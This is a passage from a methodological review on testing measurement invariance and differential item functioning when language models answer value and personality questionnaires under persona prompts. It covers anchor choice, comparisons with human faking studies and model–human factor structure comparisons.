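With enough runs, any difference becomes statistically significant, so the size of the DIF matters more than its p-value. The testing industry often converts the odds ratio to the Educational Testing Service's delta scale by multiplying its logarithm by 2.35. In the example, this gives 2.35 × ln 4.5 ≈ 3.5. By the usual rule, an absolute delta below 1 is negligible, from 1 to 1.5 is moderate, and 1.5 or more is large. A delta of 1.5 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.89, about the difference between 50% and 35% endorsement.

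A delta of 3.5 is therefore far into the "large" range, but the rule comes from ability tests, where items have right answers and the groups are usually different kinds of people. Nobody has established what counts as a large DIF effect for a sentence inserted into a prompt. The categories are rough even for ordinary yes-or-no items. When Cichrová and colleagues simulated items with known uniform DIF, the delta rule classified 59% of cases correctly overall, 83% of the large effects but only 33% of the negligible ones.

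Their analysis of a health survey shows that DIF can be statistically significant but small. They compared 92,198 fifteen-year-olds with 88,355 eleven-year-olds on eight symptoms, and six showed significant uniform DIF. Backache was one of them, but its delta was 0.66, which is negligible. The delta for sleep difficulties was 1.66, and among adolescents with an average total score, about 83% of the older group and 70% of the younger reported trouble sleeping.

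Simulation can also set a significance threshold that suits unusual respondents. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applied the Mantel-Haenszel method to a safety benchmark with AI models as respondents. It generated 5,000 data sets without DIF from its fitted model, took the largest item statistic in each, and used the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold. This guards against false alarms when testing many items, but it doesn't show whether an effect is big enough to matter.

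### Why the data cannot separate a latent change from uniform DIF

All of these methods compare one item with others that the researcher assumes are free of DIF. These other items are called anchor items, and the researcher uses them to put the two conditions on a common scale. In the Mantel-Haenszel method, the items that make up the rest score are the anchor items.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the loadings are equal in both conditions, the persona shifts item $i$ by $\Delta\tau_i + \lambda_i\kappa$, the change in its intercept plus its loading times the rise in the latent value. Now pick any number $c$, add it to $\kappa$, and subtract $\lambda_i c$ from each $\Delta\tau_i$:

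$$(\Delta\tau_i - \lambda_i c) + \lambda_i(\kappa + c) = \Delta\tau_i + \lambda_i\kappa$$

A change in the value and a change in how the items work can produce the same item shifts. Suppose the four items of the earlier example had all risen in proportion to their loadings, by 0.50, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. The value may have risen by 0.5 while the items work as before, or the value may not have moved and the persona may have raised each intercept by exactly the observed amount. Both explanations fit the data equally well, however many answers are collected. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, describe the same ambiguity for yes-or-no items and note that it is the only one in their model when there are at least three items and large samples.

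This is a serious limitation for persona prompts. If a prompt raised scores on every security item in proportion to the item's loading, a DIF analysis would not detect it, because the analyst would attribute the whole shift to the security value.

The derivation also suggests checking whether a shift moves strongly loaded items more than weakly loaded ones. A pure latent change has to do this, so a shift without that pattern cannot be a latent change alone. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) comes close to this check, though for reading comprehension rather than values, using personas of students with low, middle and high proficiency. How much the persona changed performance on an item was unrelated to how well the item separated strong from weak human students (ρ = −.039). But the personas had little effect: only 8 of 42 models scored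 in the right order, and the average gap between high and low was 0.56 percentage points. The same result would be stronger evidence if it came from a prompt that produced a large shift.

### Choosing anchors, and what happens when most items are affected

A researcher can resolve the ambiguity by choosing an anchor, an item assumed to have no DIF, which leaves only one possible value of $c$. A wrong anchor also fixes $c$, but at the wrong value. Wallin and Huang give an example with five equally loaded items whose true DIF is 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits. An analyst who anchors on the fifth item will find DIF of −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The three items without DIF now look biased, and the item with the most DIF appears to have none. The estimated latent value is also 0.8 logits too high, and no fit statistic reveals the error.

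Comparisons between items, however, do not depend on the choice of anchor. In both versions, the fifth item moved 0.8 logits further than the first. A difference like this is often enough to show that something is wrong with the pair, but not which item is responsible.

The safest anchors are items that the researcher has some outside reason to believe are free of DIF. For the officer prompt, those might be security items that share no words with it. Without such a reason, many researchers select anchors from the data through a procedure called purification. They test each item against all the others, drop the items that show DIF, recompute the rest score from those that remain, and repeat until the set stops changing. A longer anchor set gives more precise estimates, but each added item increases the risk of including one with DIF.

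Purification works when most items are free of DIF and the few that have it stand out. Chen and colleagues make the condition precise for an alternative method, which chooses the value of $c$ that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects. With equal loadings, this amounts to setting the median effect to zero, and it finds the correct value whenever more than half of the items are free of DIF. In Wallin and Huang's example the median is zero, so the method finds the correct value.

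If the persona prompt instead affects three of the five items, with true DIF of 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the median is 0.8. The method then overestimates the rise in the value by 0.8 and gives the two sound items a DIF of −0.8. Purification also fails. Compared with the average of the other four items, each sound item is 0.6 too low and each affected item is only 0.4 too high, so the procedure removes the sound items first. It then stops because the remaining three agree perfectly. This failure combines what statisticians call masking, where affected items hide one another, and swamping, where they make sound items look affected.

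School tests rarely have DIF in most of their items, because test developers try to remove biased items before the test is used. Chen and colleagues defend their majority assumption partly on those grounds. Nobody has screened the PVQ for DIF under persona prompts, and a prompt about safety might well affect most of the security items. Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF in one direction among the field's unsolved problems. They advise repeating the analysis with several plausible anchor sets and reporting how much the estimate changes. If the latent rise is 0.5 with one defensible set and 0.1 with another, reporting only one estimate would be misleading.

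### Explaining DIF by the features of items

Finding DIF does not explain why it occurs. To explain it, a researcher can treat the items as data and test whether those with certain features shift more.

Medical statisticians have already estimated item-level effects for a randomised treatment, which is what a persona prompt amounts to. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus et al., 2024) pools 24 antidepressant trials with 5,313 patients and a 17-item depression scale. Its model gives each item its own treatment effect, equal to the average effect plus a deviation, and the deviation is uniform DIF caused by the drug. The average effect was −0.20 logits, and the deviations had a standard deviation of 0.18, nearly as large. The six items in a well-known subscale of core symptoms responded more strongly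 than the other eleven, and membership in that subscale explained half of the variation in treatment effects between items.

They also estimated how the drug might affect a similar symptom that the scale leaves out. The 95% range ran from −0.58, a strong benefit, to +0.17, a slight harm. The same calculation would suit persona prompts well, because it would estimate whether a new security item would also shift. Allowing for differences between items nearly doubled the standard error of the average effect. Running a language model more times cannot reduce this added uncertainty, because it comes from having a limited number of items.

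For the officer prompt, the regression could take this form, with $D_i$ for the DIF of item $i$ in log odds, scored so that higher means more security:

$$D_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1\,\text{overlap}_i + \gamma_2\,\text{recognisability}_i + \gamma_3\,\text{reversed}_i + \gamma_4\,\text{desirability}_i + \gamma_5\lambda_i + u_i$$

| Feature | How to score it | What a slope would suggest |
|---|---|---|
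| Overlap | Content words shared with the prompt | Positive: the model responds to repeated words |
| Recognisability | Share of raters who can name the value from the item alone | Positive: the model answers where the value is obvious |
| Reversed | 1 for a reverse-keyed item, 0 otherwise | Negative: the persona makes the model agree more with everything |
| Desirability | Ratings of how good the endorsed answer sounds | Positive: the persona makes the model present itself better |

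The regression includes the loading $\lambda_i$ because changing the anchor changes each $D_i$ by a constant multiple of $\lambda_i$. The coefficient $\gamma_5$ absorbs that change, and the slopes for the other features stay the same. A researcher can therefore learn why some items shift more than others without settling how much of the total shift is real.

Some evidence suggests that these features matter. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports that when models wrote persona descriptions from personality scores, some sentences closely matched items from the questionnaire that produced the scores. Overlap may therefore be high whenever the same questionnaire is used to create a persona and later to test it. On recognisability, Song and colleagues found that removing cues to the value being measured made models' answers to items for the same value less consistent. Training models to follow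 instructions strengthened the value-specific pattern on the original PVQ items but not on the items without those cues.

Desirability ratings are easy to get from language models. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated 100 personality items 30 times, and their average ratings correlated at .993. The two models could share a bias, though, so a sample of human ratings would be a useful check.

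The number of items is a bigger obstacle, because five predictors need dozens, far more than any version of the PVQ has for security. The features are also correlated, because an item that repeats the word "safety" is usually easy to recognise. Writing each item in several versions, with and without the shared word and in both directions, would solve both problems.

No published study appears to have run this regression on a value questionnaire with persona prompts, but several have done parts of it. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models without personas and found that the models differed mainly along one dimension. Six human-rated features explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to that dimension, and social desirability was the strongest predictor. *Finding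 Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models to predict gender DIF in school tests from the item text and traced the predictions to particular words. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* looks for the task features that make problems unusually easy or hard for chatbots compared with human learners. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* does use personas, but with a depression scale, and its text analysis pointed to sampling variance more than to item wording.

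The closest experiment, *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026), varies the prompt instead of comparing items. It gave two personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models under five personas, then reworded the persona, the instruction and the item and changed the symbols for the answer options, all without changing the meaning. For a substantial share of items, these changes accounted for more than half of the variation that the design could explain, and so more than the personas did.

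## What invariance failures reveal about surface compliance

When a persona prompt breaks measurement invariance, the model may merely be complying with the persona description. Psychologists can check this inference on people by producing compliance on purpose. For example, a researcher can tell volunteers to answer like an ideal job applicant, which changes their scores but not their personalities. Invariance tests on these answers show how compliance appears in the results when it is known to be present.

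The human studies below all measure personality, using one of two designs. In instructed-faking experiments, participants answer honestly or follow an instruction to make a good impression. In field studies, researchers compare job applicants, who have a reason to flatter themselves, with people who have less reason, such as employees already doing the job (incumbents). Field studies are more realistic, but applicants and incumbents may also differ in personality.

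### Factor structure and item functioning when people fake

Early results suggested that faking badly damages a questionnaire. Schmit and Ryan (1993), in *The Big-5 in Personnel-Selection*, found that the five-factor model fitted students' answers to a Big Five questionnaire but not those of job applicants, which pointed to an extra "ideal-employee" factor. Yang (2006), in *Effect of Applicant Faking on Measurement Properties of the Global Personality Inventory*, explains that this factor combined four of the Big Five. Yang also describes an experiment by Ellingson, Sackett and Hough in which the same people answered honestly and while faking. The inventory's scales correlated at .46 on average in the honest answers and .83 in the faked ones. Someone who wants to look good agrees with attractive statements whatever trait they measure, so scores on different scales rise together.

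Tests of single items gave milder results. In *Modeling faking good on personality items*, Zickar and Robie (1999) told military recruits to answer honestly, to fake, or to fake with coaching. Faking raised the latent trait scores considerably, but few items functioned differently. Faking also added common variance unrelated to the traits, which testing one item at a time can easily miss.

Field studies disagree more sharply. Robie et al. (2001), in *Measurement equivalence between applicant and incumbent groups*, compared 999 applicants for sales manager jobs with 796 sales managers at the same retailer. The applicants scored about half a standard deviation higher, but there was almost no DIF. Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2001), in *Effects of the Testing Situation on Item Responding*, found that items and scales functioned differently across testing situations and concluded that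 faking harms validity. They also warned against studying faking by splitting a sample according to scores on an impression-management scale, the method behind the large DIF count in *Differential Functioning by High and Low Impression Management Groups*. *Do Applicants and Incumbents Respond to Personality Item Similarly?* (2011) found DIF in more than half the items, but only 11 of them showed it in the predicted direction.

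In *An Item-Level Analysis for Detecting Faking on Personality Tests*, Liu and Zhang (2020) had students take a personality test twice, three weeks apart, once honestly and once as if applying for a job they really wanted.

| Study | Comparison | Items with DIF or a shifted position |
|---|---|---|
| Zickar and Robie | Faking vs honest recruits | 11 of 56 |
| Zickar and Robie | Coached faking vs honest recruits | 14 of 56 |
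| Robie et al. | Applicants vs incumbents | 2 of 47 |
| *Do Applicants and Incumbents Respond to Personality Item Similarly?* | Applicants vs incumbents | 50 of 90 |
| *Differential Functioning by High and Low Impression Management Groups* | Applicants with high vs low impression-management scores | 35 of 55 |
| Liu and Zhang | The same students faking vs honest | 3 of 16 for conscientiousness, about half for neuroticism |

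The share of affected items ranges from 4% to 64% across studies, partly because the studies used different questionnaires, samples and statistical models. A DIF count is a poor way to detect faking. When Liu and Zhang used the item shifts to tell faked from honest responding, the accuracy was not significantly better than chance.

The interpretation of these results also depends on how one thinks faking works. Liu and Zhang follow a "changing-item" view, in which the faker's trait level stays fixed and the item parameters change. On the alternative view, the faker answers as someone with more of the trait would, and the item parameters stay the same. Zickar and Robie's experiment fits the alternative better because it found a large latent shift with few item differences, although the same data can fit either view depending on the choice of anchor items. If fakers do answer as people with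 more of the trait would, there is no reason to expect an invariance test to fail.

### Language models told to make a good impression

Language models shift towards socially desirable answers even without being told to. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) varied the number of Big Five questions per prompt in tests of models without personas. As the number rose from one to 20, GPT-4's scores on extraversion, conscientiousness, openness and agreeableness rose by about 0.75 points, or 1.22 standard deviations of human scores. When the prompt announced a Big Five survey, one question was enough to produce the bias. All the tested models showed the bias, and it was stronger in larger and more recent ones.

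A model without a persona is therefore not a neutral baseline. If its answers are already near the socially desirable end of the scale, a kind persona can't raise them much. A gruff persona may lower them partly by removing an existing bias.

The closest match to the human experiments is *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji gave nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the same 50 personas, each with specified levels of the Big Five traits. The models rated 60 statements twice with the same persona descriptions, first instructed to answer honestly and then to make a really good impression. Under the second instruction, scores moved significantly in the flattering direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait.

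The researchers then put the same statements into 30 pairs matched for desirability. For example, the model picks whether getting chores done right away or making friends easily describes it more accurately. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The models' scores still correlated with their assigned personas, mostly at .50 or higher, though ratings of single statements often matched the personas more closely.

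Matched pairs make it hard to look good on everything, but they would also conceal a real improvement on everything. Suppose every trait rises by $\delta$ in the desirable direction, and the two attractive statements in a pair have loadings $a_L$ and $a_R$. In the scoring model, the preference for the right-hand statement changes by

$$\frac{(a_R - a_L)\,\delta}{\sqrt{2}}$$

With equal loadings this is zero, so the small shifts on matched pairs show that the good impression did not favour particular traits. They can't show that it was fake, which we know in this experiment only from the instruction.

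The experiment also doesn't show whether the items worked the same way in both conditions. Okada and colleagues fitted one item response model to the responses from all nine models under both instructions, so they assumed equal loadings and thresholds without testing whether they were equal.

### From a failed test to surface compliance

The argument that a failed invariance test reveals compliance has five steps.

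1. If a persona changes only the value, the items keep their loadings and intercepts.
2. Under this persona, some loadings or intercepts changed.
3. So the persona affected some answers by a route other than the value.
4. That route was surface compliance.
5. So the shift will not appear outside the questionnaire.

The opening claim is only as good as the factor model it follows from. The claim fails when answers cluster at the end of the scale, as Welzel and colleagues pointed out for surveys of people. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) goes further and calls invariance results irrelevant to judging a model's ability to simulate people, because human groups often fail the same tests. That objection is weaker against comparisons of one model with itself.

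Deciding whether the loadings or intercepts changed takes statistical judgement, and different methods can give different answers. Yang compared 132 applicants with 243 incumbents, all Chinese managers, and found unequal intercepts for three of the Big Five, but three procedures for locating the responsible scales gave different results. Guenole, Brown and Lim note that when the same people answer honestly and then fake, the analyst should treat them as one group measured twice. The same applies to biographies run with and without the officer prompt.

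If both claims hold, something besides the value must have affected the answers, but it may account for only part of the shift. In the four-item example, the fourth item had an artifact of 1.2 points, and the value had still risen by 0.5.

Attributing the failure to compliance is the weakest step. Compliance breaks invariance only if it affects some items more than their loadings predict, and many other things can have the same effect. Suppose compliance and a trait-like change seem equally likely beforehand, and a scalar test fails in 60% of compliance cases and 40% of trait-like cases. A failure then raises the probability of compliance from 50% to only 60%. These rates are invented, but the human studies give little reason to expect the test to fail in nearly every compliance case.

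The final step does not follow either, because questionnaire answers contain no information about how the model behaves elsewhere. A persona could distort the answers to half the items and also change the model's advice.

### Five patterns and their rival explanations

How invariance fails is more informative than the fact that it fails. Surface compliance could explain each of the following patterns, but so could at least one other plausible cause.

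**DIF only on items that echo the prompt.** The officer prompt mentions safety, and only the items containing "safety" or "safe" move further than the rest. A complying model might answer most extremely where the prompt makes the expected answer obvious. But if the other security items don't move at all, word matching is a simpler explanation, and the shift is an item artifact. A third possibility is that the role changes what the item means. The word "safety" may make a police officer think of crime and public order, while most people may think of household hazards such as fire.

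Psychologists call this a frame-of-reference effect. *Frame-of-Reference Effects on Personality Scale Scores and Criterion-Related Validity* (Schmit, Ryan and colleagues, 1995) studied it by varying both the instructions (general or for applicants) and the items (general or specific to work). *Personnel selection and the five-factor model* (Smith, Hanges and Dickson, 2001) lists it separately from socially desirable responding as a challenge to using the Big Five with applicants. An applicant who reports being tidy may be accurately describing their habits at the office but not at home. To separate the explanations for a model, a researcher can remove the sentence about safety from the officer persona, then add it to a florist persona. The extra shift should follow the sentence if the model is matching words, and the occupation if the meaning of the items has changed.

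If intercepts shift while loadings stay equal, the persona adds a constant to certain answers, whatever the biography says. Compliance would produce this pattern if a model playing an officer raised its answer on every item it recognised as being about security, regardless of how strongly the item loads. So would a tendency to agree, which reverse-keyed items expose. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), an earlier test of three models on a Big Five questionnaire found agreement with both an item and its opposite, with a bias of up to 1.5 scale points.

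They do not reveal a preference for attractive answers, because rejecting the careless neighbour also looks good. An unflattering item that still fits the persona works better, such as a portrait of someone who distrusts new neighbours until they prove harmless. A model complying with the officer prompt should agree more with this portrait, while a model giving attractive answers should not.

Factor loadings fall if the persona's answer overrides the biography. This looks like surface compliance, but ceiling effects and safety training, which teaches models to decline some requests, also lower loadings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites refusal rates near 30% for major models on standard human scales.

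Refusals can change loadings all by themselves. Suppose a model declines an item with probability $p$, regardless of the biography, and the researcher records each refusal as 3.5, the midpoint of the six-point scale. The expected answer becomes

$$(1-p)(\tau + \lambda\xi) + 3.5p$$

and the apparent loading is $(1-p)\lambda$. If the model refuses 30% of the time without a persona and 5% of the time as the officer, the apparent loading rises from 0.70λ to 0.95λ. The metric test can then fail although the item works identically whenever the model answers it. Reporting refusals separately avoids this error, but dropping them may leave a different mix of biographies in each condition.

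A mixture of response strategies causes a similar problem. Seitz et al. (2025), in *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, point out that people fake in qualitatively different ways, so a single measurement model can give biased estimates. A language model might play the officer in most runs, refuse in a few and choose the midpoint in others, in which case the average loading would not describe any of these strategies.

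One possible sign of faking is that items cohere more tightly than they do in humans. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* lists inflated correlations between items and between scales among the known effects of faking. However, *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* reports that faking lowers reliability. Both can be right, because faking adds a shared source of variance, which can raise correlations, and also pushes everyone towards the same end of the scale, which can lower reliability.

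Language models show the tighter pattern without being told to fake. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven scales, which covered personality, mood, empathy and similar topics, but not values. They showed each of 14 models a student's answers to one scale and asked it to predict the student's answers to the others. The model predicted each item in a separate call, so it could not make later answers match earlier ones.

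Hsu and colleagues then regressed the correlations from the models' predictions on the human correlations. A slope of 1.5 means that if one pair of subscales correlates .20 more strongly than another among humans, the difference in the model's predictions is about .30. The slope was 0.52 for the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 1.53 for the one with 14 billion, so small models understated the differences among the human correlations and larger ones exaggerated them. In a smaller check on the 14-billion-parameter model, the slope was still 1.40 after they removed the scale names.

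The exaggeration could simply reflect noise in human answers, which weakens correlations. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For scales with alphas of .70 and .80, an observed correlation of .30 becomes .30/√.56 = .40. After this correction, the slopes for models with at least 7 billion parameters were still 1.19 to 1.39. An earlier study by Liu and colleagues, which Hsu and colleagues discuss, found corrected slopes near 1.0, so the size of the remaining exaggeration is uncertain.

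Such exaggeration suggests that models use a simplified theory of people, in which a lonely student is also anxious, unhappy and withdrawn. A model would draw on that theory whether it was merely complying with the persona or the persona was consistently shaping its behaviour, so tight coherence is poor evidence for either explanation.

The pattern that best fits surface compliance is an invariant shift in questionnaire answers with no matching change elsewhere. Song and colleagues found a gap between questionnaire answers and replies to everyday requests, but this gap fits the pattern only if the questionnaire items are also invariant.

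Even here, other explanations are possible. The situation may call for different conduct. For example, an officer who cares about safety could still tell a 19-year-old nephew that a supervised year at sea is a fine idea. The transfer tasks may also not be sensitive enough to detect a modest shift. Safety training can also block the behaviour. A daredevil persona may endorse every stimulation item and then refuse to recommend jumping off a roof, because the model would refuse that under any persona.

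Testing opposite personas helps identify answers that safety training may be blocking. If the cautious officer persona makes advice more cautious but the daredevil persona leaves it unchanged, safety training is a plausible cause. If neither persona changes the advice, and the tasks leave room for change in both directions, surface compliance becomes more likely. The daredevil persona should also be tested on a choice where no safety rule applies, such as whether to try an unfamiliar restaurant or go to the usual one.

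### Why consistent compliance passes

Anglim, Morse and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Job Applicants to Non-applicants Using an Item-level Bifactor Model*, give a human example of response distortion that an invariance test barely detected. They compared 1,613 job applicants with 1,613 people of similar age and gender who took the same 200-item personality inventory for research. The applicants scored 0.73 to 1.06 standard deviations higher on honesty-humility, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Holding loadings and intercepts equal reduced CFI by only about .01, around the usual cut-off. Anyone relying on that test could easily have reported the distortion as a large difference in personality.

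Of these people, 260 applicants and 347 non-applicants took another personality questionnaire purely for research, on average 1.6 years after the first. In this subset, the average gap between the two groups on the four traits fell from 0.81 standard deviations to 0.15, so the job application had produced most of the original gap. This shows that the shift did not carry over to a different setting, but the follow-up was still a questionnaire and did not measure conduct at work.

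The model fit the two groups much worse when their error variances were constrained to be equal, and Yang found unequal error variances for conscientiousness and extraversion. Failing this strict invariance test doesn't by itself show surface compliance, because a persona that makes answers more uniform will fail it whether or not its effect transfers.

Perfect compliance is invisible for a simple reason. Suppose the model infers from the prompt that a retired officer's security value is $\xi^*$, recognises every security item, and answers as a person at that level would:

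$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i\,\xi^* + \varepsilon_i$$

This equation is identical to the one for a real rise to $\xi^*$. The better the model understands what officers are like and how the items work, the more easily it passes the invariance test. Sühr and colleagues describe invariance as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations, but it is not sufficient.

Anglim and colleagues could partly separate personality from self-presentation by adding a second factor, which affects every item according to how flattering it is. With $\eta$ for this evaluative factor and $\gamma_i$ for an item's loading on it,

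$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \gamma_i\,\eta + \varepsilon_i$$

The applicants scored 1.31 standard deviations higher on the evaluative factor, and their average lead on the four traits fell from 0.88 to 0.30. The method works because items for the same trait differ in how flattering they are.

For persona prompts, the second factor would represent compliance, with higher loadings for items whose value is easier to recognise. If each item's compliance loading is proportional to its value loading, so that $\gamma_i = k\lambda_i$, the two terms combine into $\lambda_i(\xi + k\eta)$ and no amount of data from these items can separate them. A standard value questionnaire comes close to this case. To separate them, the researcher needs either items that measure the value well without making it obvious, such as the portrait of someone who double-checks the locks, or evidence from outside the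 questionnaire.

### Combining invariance with transfer

Invariance tests are good for exposing item artifacts, and transfer tests are good for separating a trait-like change from surface compliance. The table assumes that the transfer tasks avoid the prompt's wording and allow answers to shift in either direction.

| Questionnaire result | Does the shift transfer? | Best-supported explanation | Main remaining doubt |
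|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar invariance holds | Yes | Trait-like change | The tasks may be as recognisable as the items |
| Scalar invariance holds | No | Surface compliance | Safety training or the situation may block the behaviour |
| A few items fail, and the others also shift | Yes | Trait-like change plus an item artifact | The anchor items determine the estimated size |
| A few items fail, and the others do not shift | No | Item artifact | The unaffected items may be insensitive |
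| Many items fail | Yes | A real effect that the questionnaire measures badly | The effect may concern a different value |
| Many items fail | No | Response bias or uneven compliance | Reverse-keyed and unflattering items are needed to choose |

Partial transfer will probably be common. If the officer persona changes advice about burglar alarms and holiday plans but has no effect on advice about savings, its security trait is narrower than the questionnaire score implies. A researcher can then report which situations the trait covers, and a developer can check whether those include the situations where the chatbot will be used.

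## Factor structure and item bias in answers from simulated respondents

A change in a model's answers under a persona prompt can be read as a value shift only if the items work the same way in that model with and without the prompt. Most researchers who give questionnaires to persona-prompted models test a different kind of invariance. They pool the answers from many personas as a survey sample and compare it with a human sample, which shows whether an item measures the same thing in the model as in people.

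A model can fail one test and pass the other. Suppose its intercept for item $i$ differs from the human intercept $\tau_i$ by $b_i$. If $b_i$ is the same with and without the officer prompt, it drops out of the shift:

$$(\tau_i + b_i) - (\tau_i + b_i) = 0$$

A model can fail scalar invariance against humans and still show an interpretable value shift. Conversely, a pool of 300 varied personas might reproduce the human factor structure well even if a sentence about safety distorts one item whenever it appears in a prompt.

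Nearly all the published evidence compares models with humans, and most of it concerns personality, work or skills.

### The Big Five in models from 2023

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, whose group also wrote *Position*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023; published in conference proceedings in 2025). They gave each model 100 personas made of short statements such as "I am a vegan. I practice yoga daily." The models answered the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, as each persona, either in one session or with a new session for every item. Without personas, the answers varied too little for factor analysis.

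Human answers to the BFI-2 form five components, one for each trait, with reverse-keyed items loading in the opposite direction. None of the three models produced this pattern. GPT-4 partly separated reverse-keyed items from the others.

The table gives averages over the five traits when all items shared a session. A CFI of .95 or more counts as acceptable.

| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait |
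|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | .87 | .79 | .90 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .78 | .55 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .74 | .39 |
| Llama 2 | .94 | .49 | .61 |

With one factor per trait, GPT-4's answers fit about as badly as people's, which partly supports the objection in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* that human data often fail these tests too. But splitting each trait into its three facets improved the fit for people and made it much worse for GPT-4. Llama 2 had the highest alpha but the worst one-factor fit, so a high alpha is no evidence that a model's answers have the intended factor structure.

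Sühr and colleagues conclude that the BFI-2 is not invariant between humans and these models. They inferred this from the loadings and the poor fit rather than from a formal multi-group test, which makes sense only if the factor model fits each group separately. Some of the misfit may come from the design. A hundred personas is a small sample for 60 items, and a persona that mentions yoga and a marketing job reveals little about traits such as neuroticism. The researchers also scored non-responses as the midpoint, which can weaken loadings.

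The same group also ran the persona-free experiment in which models agreed with both an item and its opposite. The models answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that 1,015,342 people had completed online. After reversing the scores of the reverse-keyed items, the researchers subtracted the average for those items from the average for the rest. A consistent respondent should score about zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, which is what a model would get if its answers averaged 3.75 out of 5 on both the statements and their opposites. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of the human respondents. Because the experiment used no personas, it measured a baseline bias and cannot show whether a persona prompt would increase or reduce it.

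### Simulated men and women

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) reports multi-group tests. In four preregistered studies, GPT-4o-mini impersonated about 300 British residents, each described by age and gender and, in three of the studies, ethnicity. The researchers used three prompt wordings and averaged the answers to each item. Two of the questionnaires already existed, one on noticing climate change and one on confidence with information technology. The researchers developed the other two, on shame about using AI and anxiety about AI, by using simulated answers to select the items.

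They compared the simulated respondents with real ones, and then simulated men with simulated women. The second comparison is between persona conditions of one model, where the prompts differ by gender.

| Questionnaire | Comparison | CFI, configural | CFI, metric | CFI, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Real vs simulated | .894 | .853 | .762 |
| Climate change | Simulated men vs women | .827 | about .82 | .640 |
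| Information technology | Real vs simulated | .953 | .937 | .906 |
| Information technology | Simulated men vs women | .954 | .953 | .932 |
| Shame about AI | Real vs simulated | .980 | .972 | .961 |
| Shame about AI | Simulated men vs women | .993 | .995 | .994 |
| Anxiety about AI | Real vs simulated | .962 | .956 | .949 |
| Anxiety about AI | Simulated men vs women | .972 | .970 | .967 |

On the information technology questionnaire, the CFI for simulated men and women fell by .021 at the scalar step, about twice the limit of .010 that Cipriani and colleagues had set. They still counted their hypothesis of gender invariance as supported. On the climate questionnaire it fell by about .18, so the word "man" or "woman" in the prompt changed answers to some items more than a common factor could explain. Only the two new questionnaires clearly passed the invariance test.

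The new questionnaires also came closest to invariance between real and simulated people. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that a model reads items in a more standardised way, which makes structures found in its answers easier to generalise. It may also have helped that the researchers kept items that already formed clean factors in the simulated data. Strict invariance still failed badly, with CFI dropping to .000 for shame and .390 for anxiety, so the error variances of real and simulated answers were very different.

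In the information technology study, each simulated person had the age and gender of a real participant. Simulated scores for communicating online correlated at .30 with real scores for the same skill, but at .35 with real scores for solving technical problems. The model had apparently learned that some groups feel more confident with technology in general, but not which skills they feel confident about.

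Finding no item bias between genders is weak evidence that stronger persona prompts won't cause it. If gender hardly changes the answers to a questionnaire, it is unlikely to bias individual items. An officer prompt that mentions safety is far more likely to bias an item about safety.

### Thirty-seven models as Lithuanian employees

The models in those two papers are now old. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 37 models available in mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 items about work performance, attitudes to change, work engagement and engagement with change. Each model received the profiles of 100 of these employees, each listing 11 facts such as age, role and sector, and answered all the items in one call.

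To compare factor structures they used Tucker's congruence coefficient. For loadings $a_i$ in the model's answers and $h_i$ in the human ones,

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_i a_i h_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \sum_i h_i^2}}$$

Congruence is 1 when two loading patterns are identical, but it is also close to 1 for many unrelated patterns. For example, three items with human loadings of .7, .6 and .8 and model loadings of .8, .7 and .6 have a congruence of .98, although the strongest human item is the weakest in the model. When every loading is positive and fairly high, congruence will be high for almost any order of loadings.

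Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the item labels 500 times and recalculated the coefficient each time, to see how high it could get by chance.

| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models above the chance range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | .828 | .365 | 30 of 37 (no valid solution for the other 7) |
| Work engagement | .859 | .764 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | .770 | .730 | 16 of 37 |
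| Engagement with change | .802 | .708 | 20 of 37 |

Work engagement had the highest congruence, but 10 models fell within the range expected by chance, including one with a coefficient of .856. The evidence for a human-like structure is much stronger for work performance, where shuffling removed most of the match.

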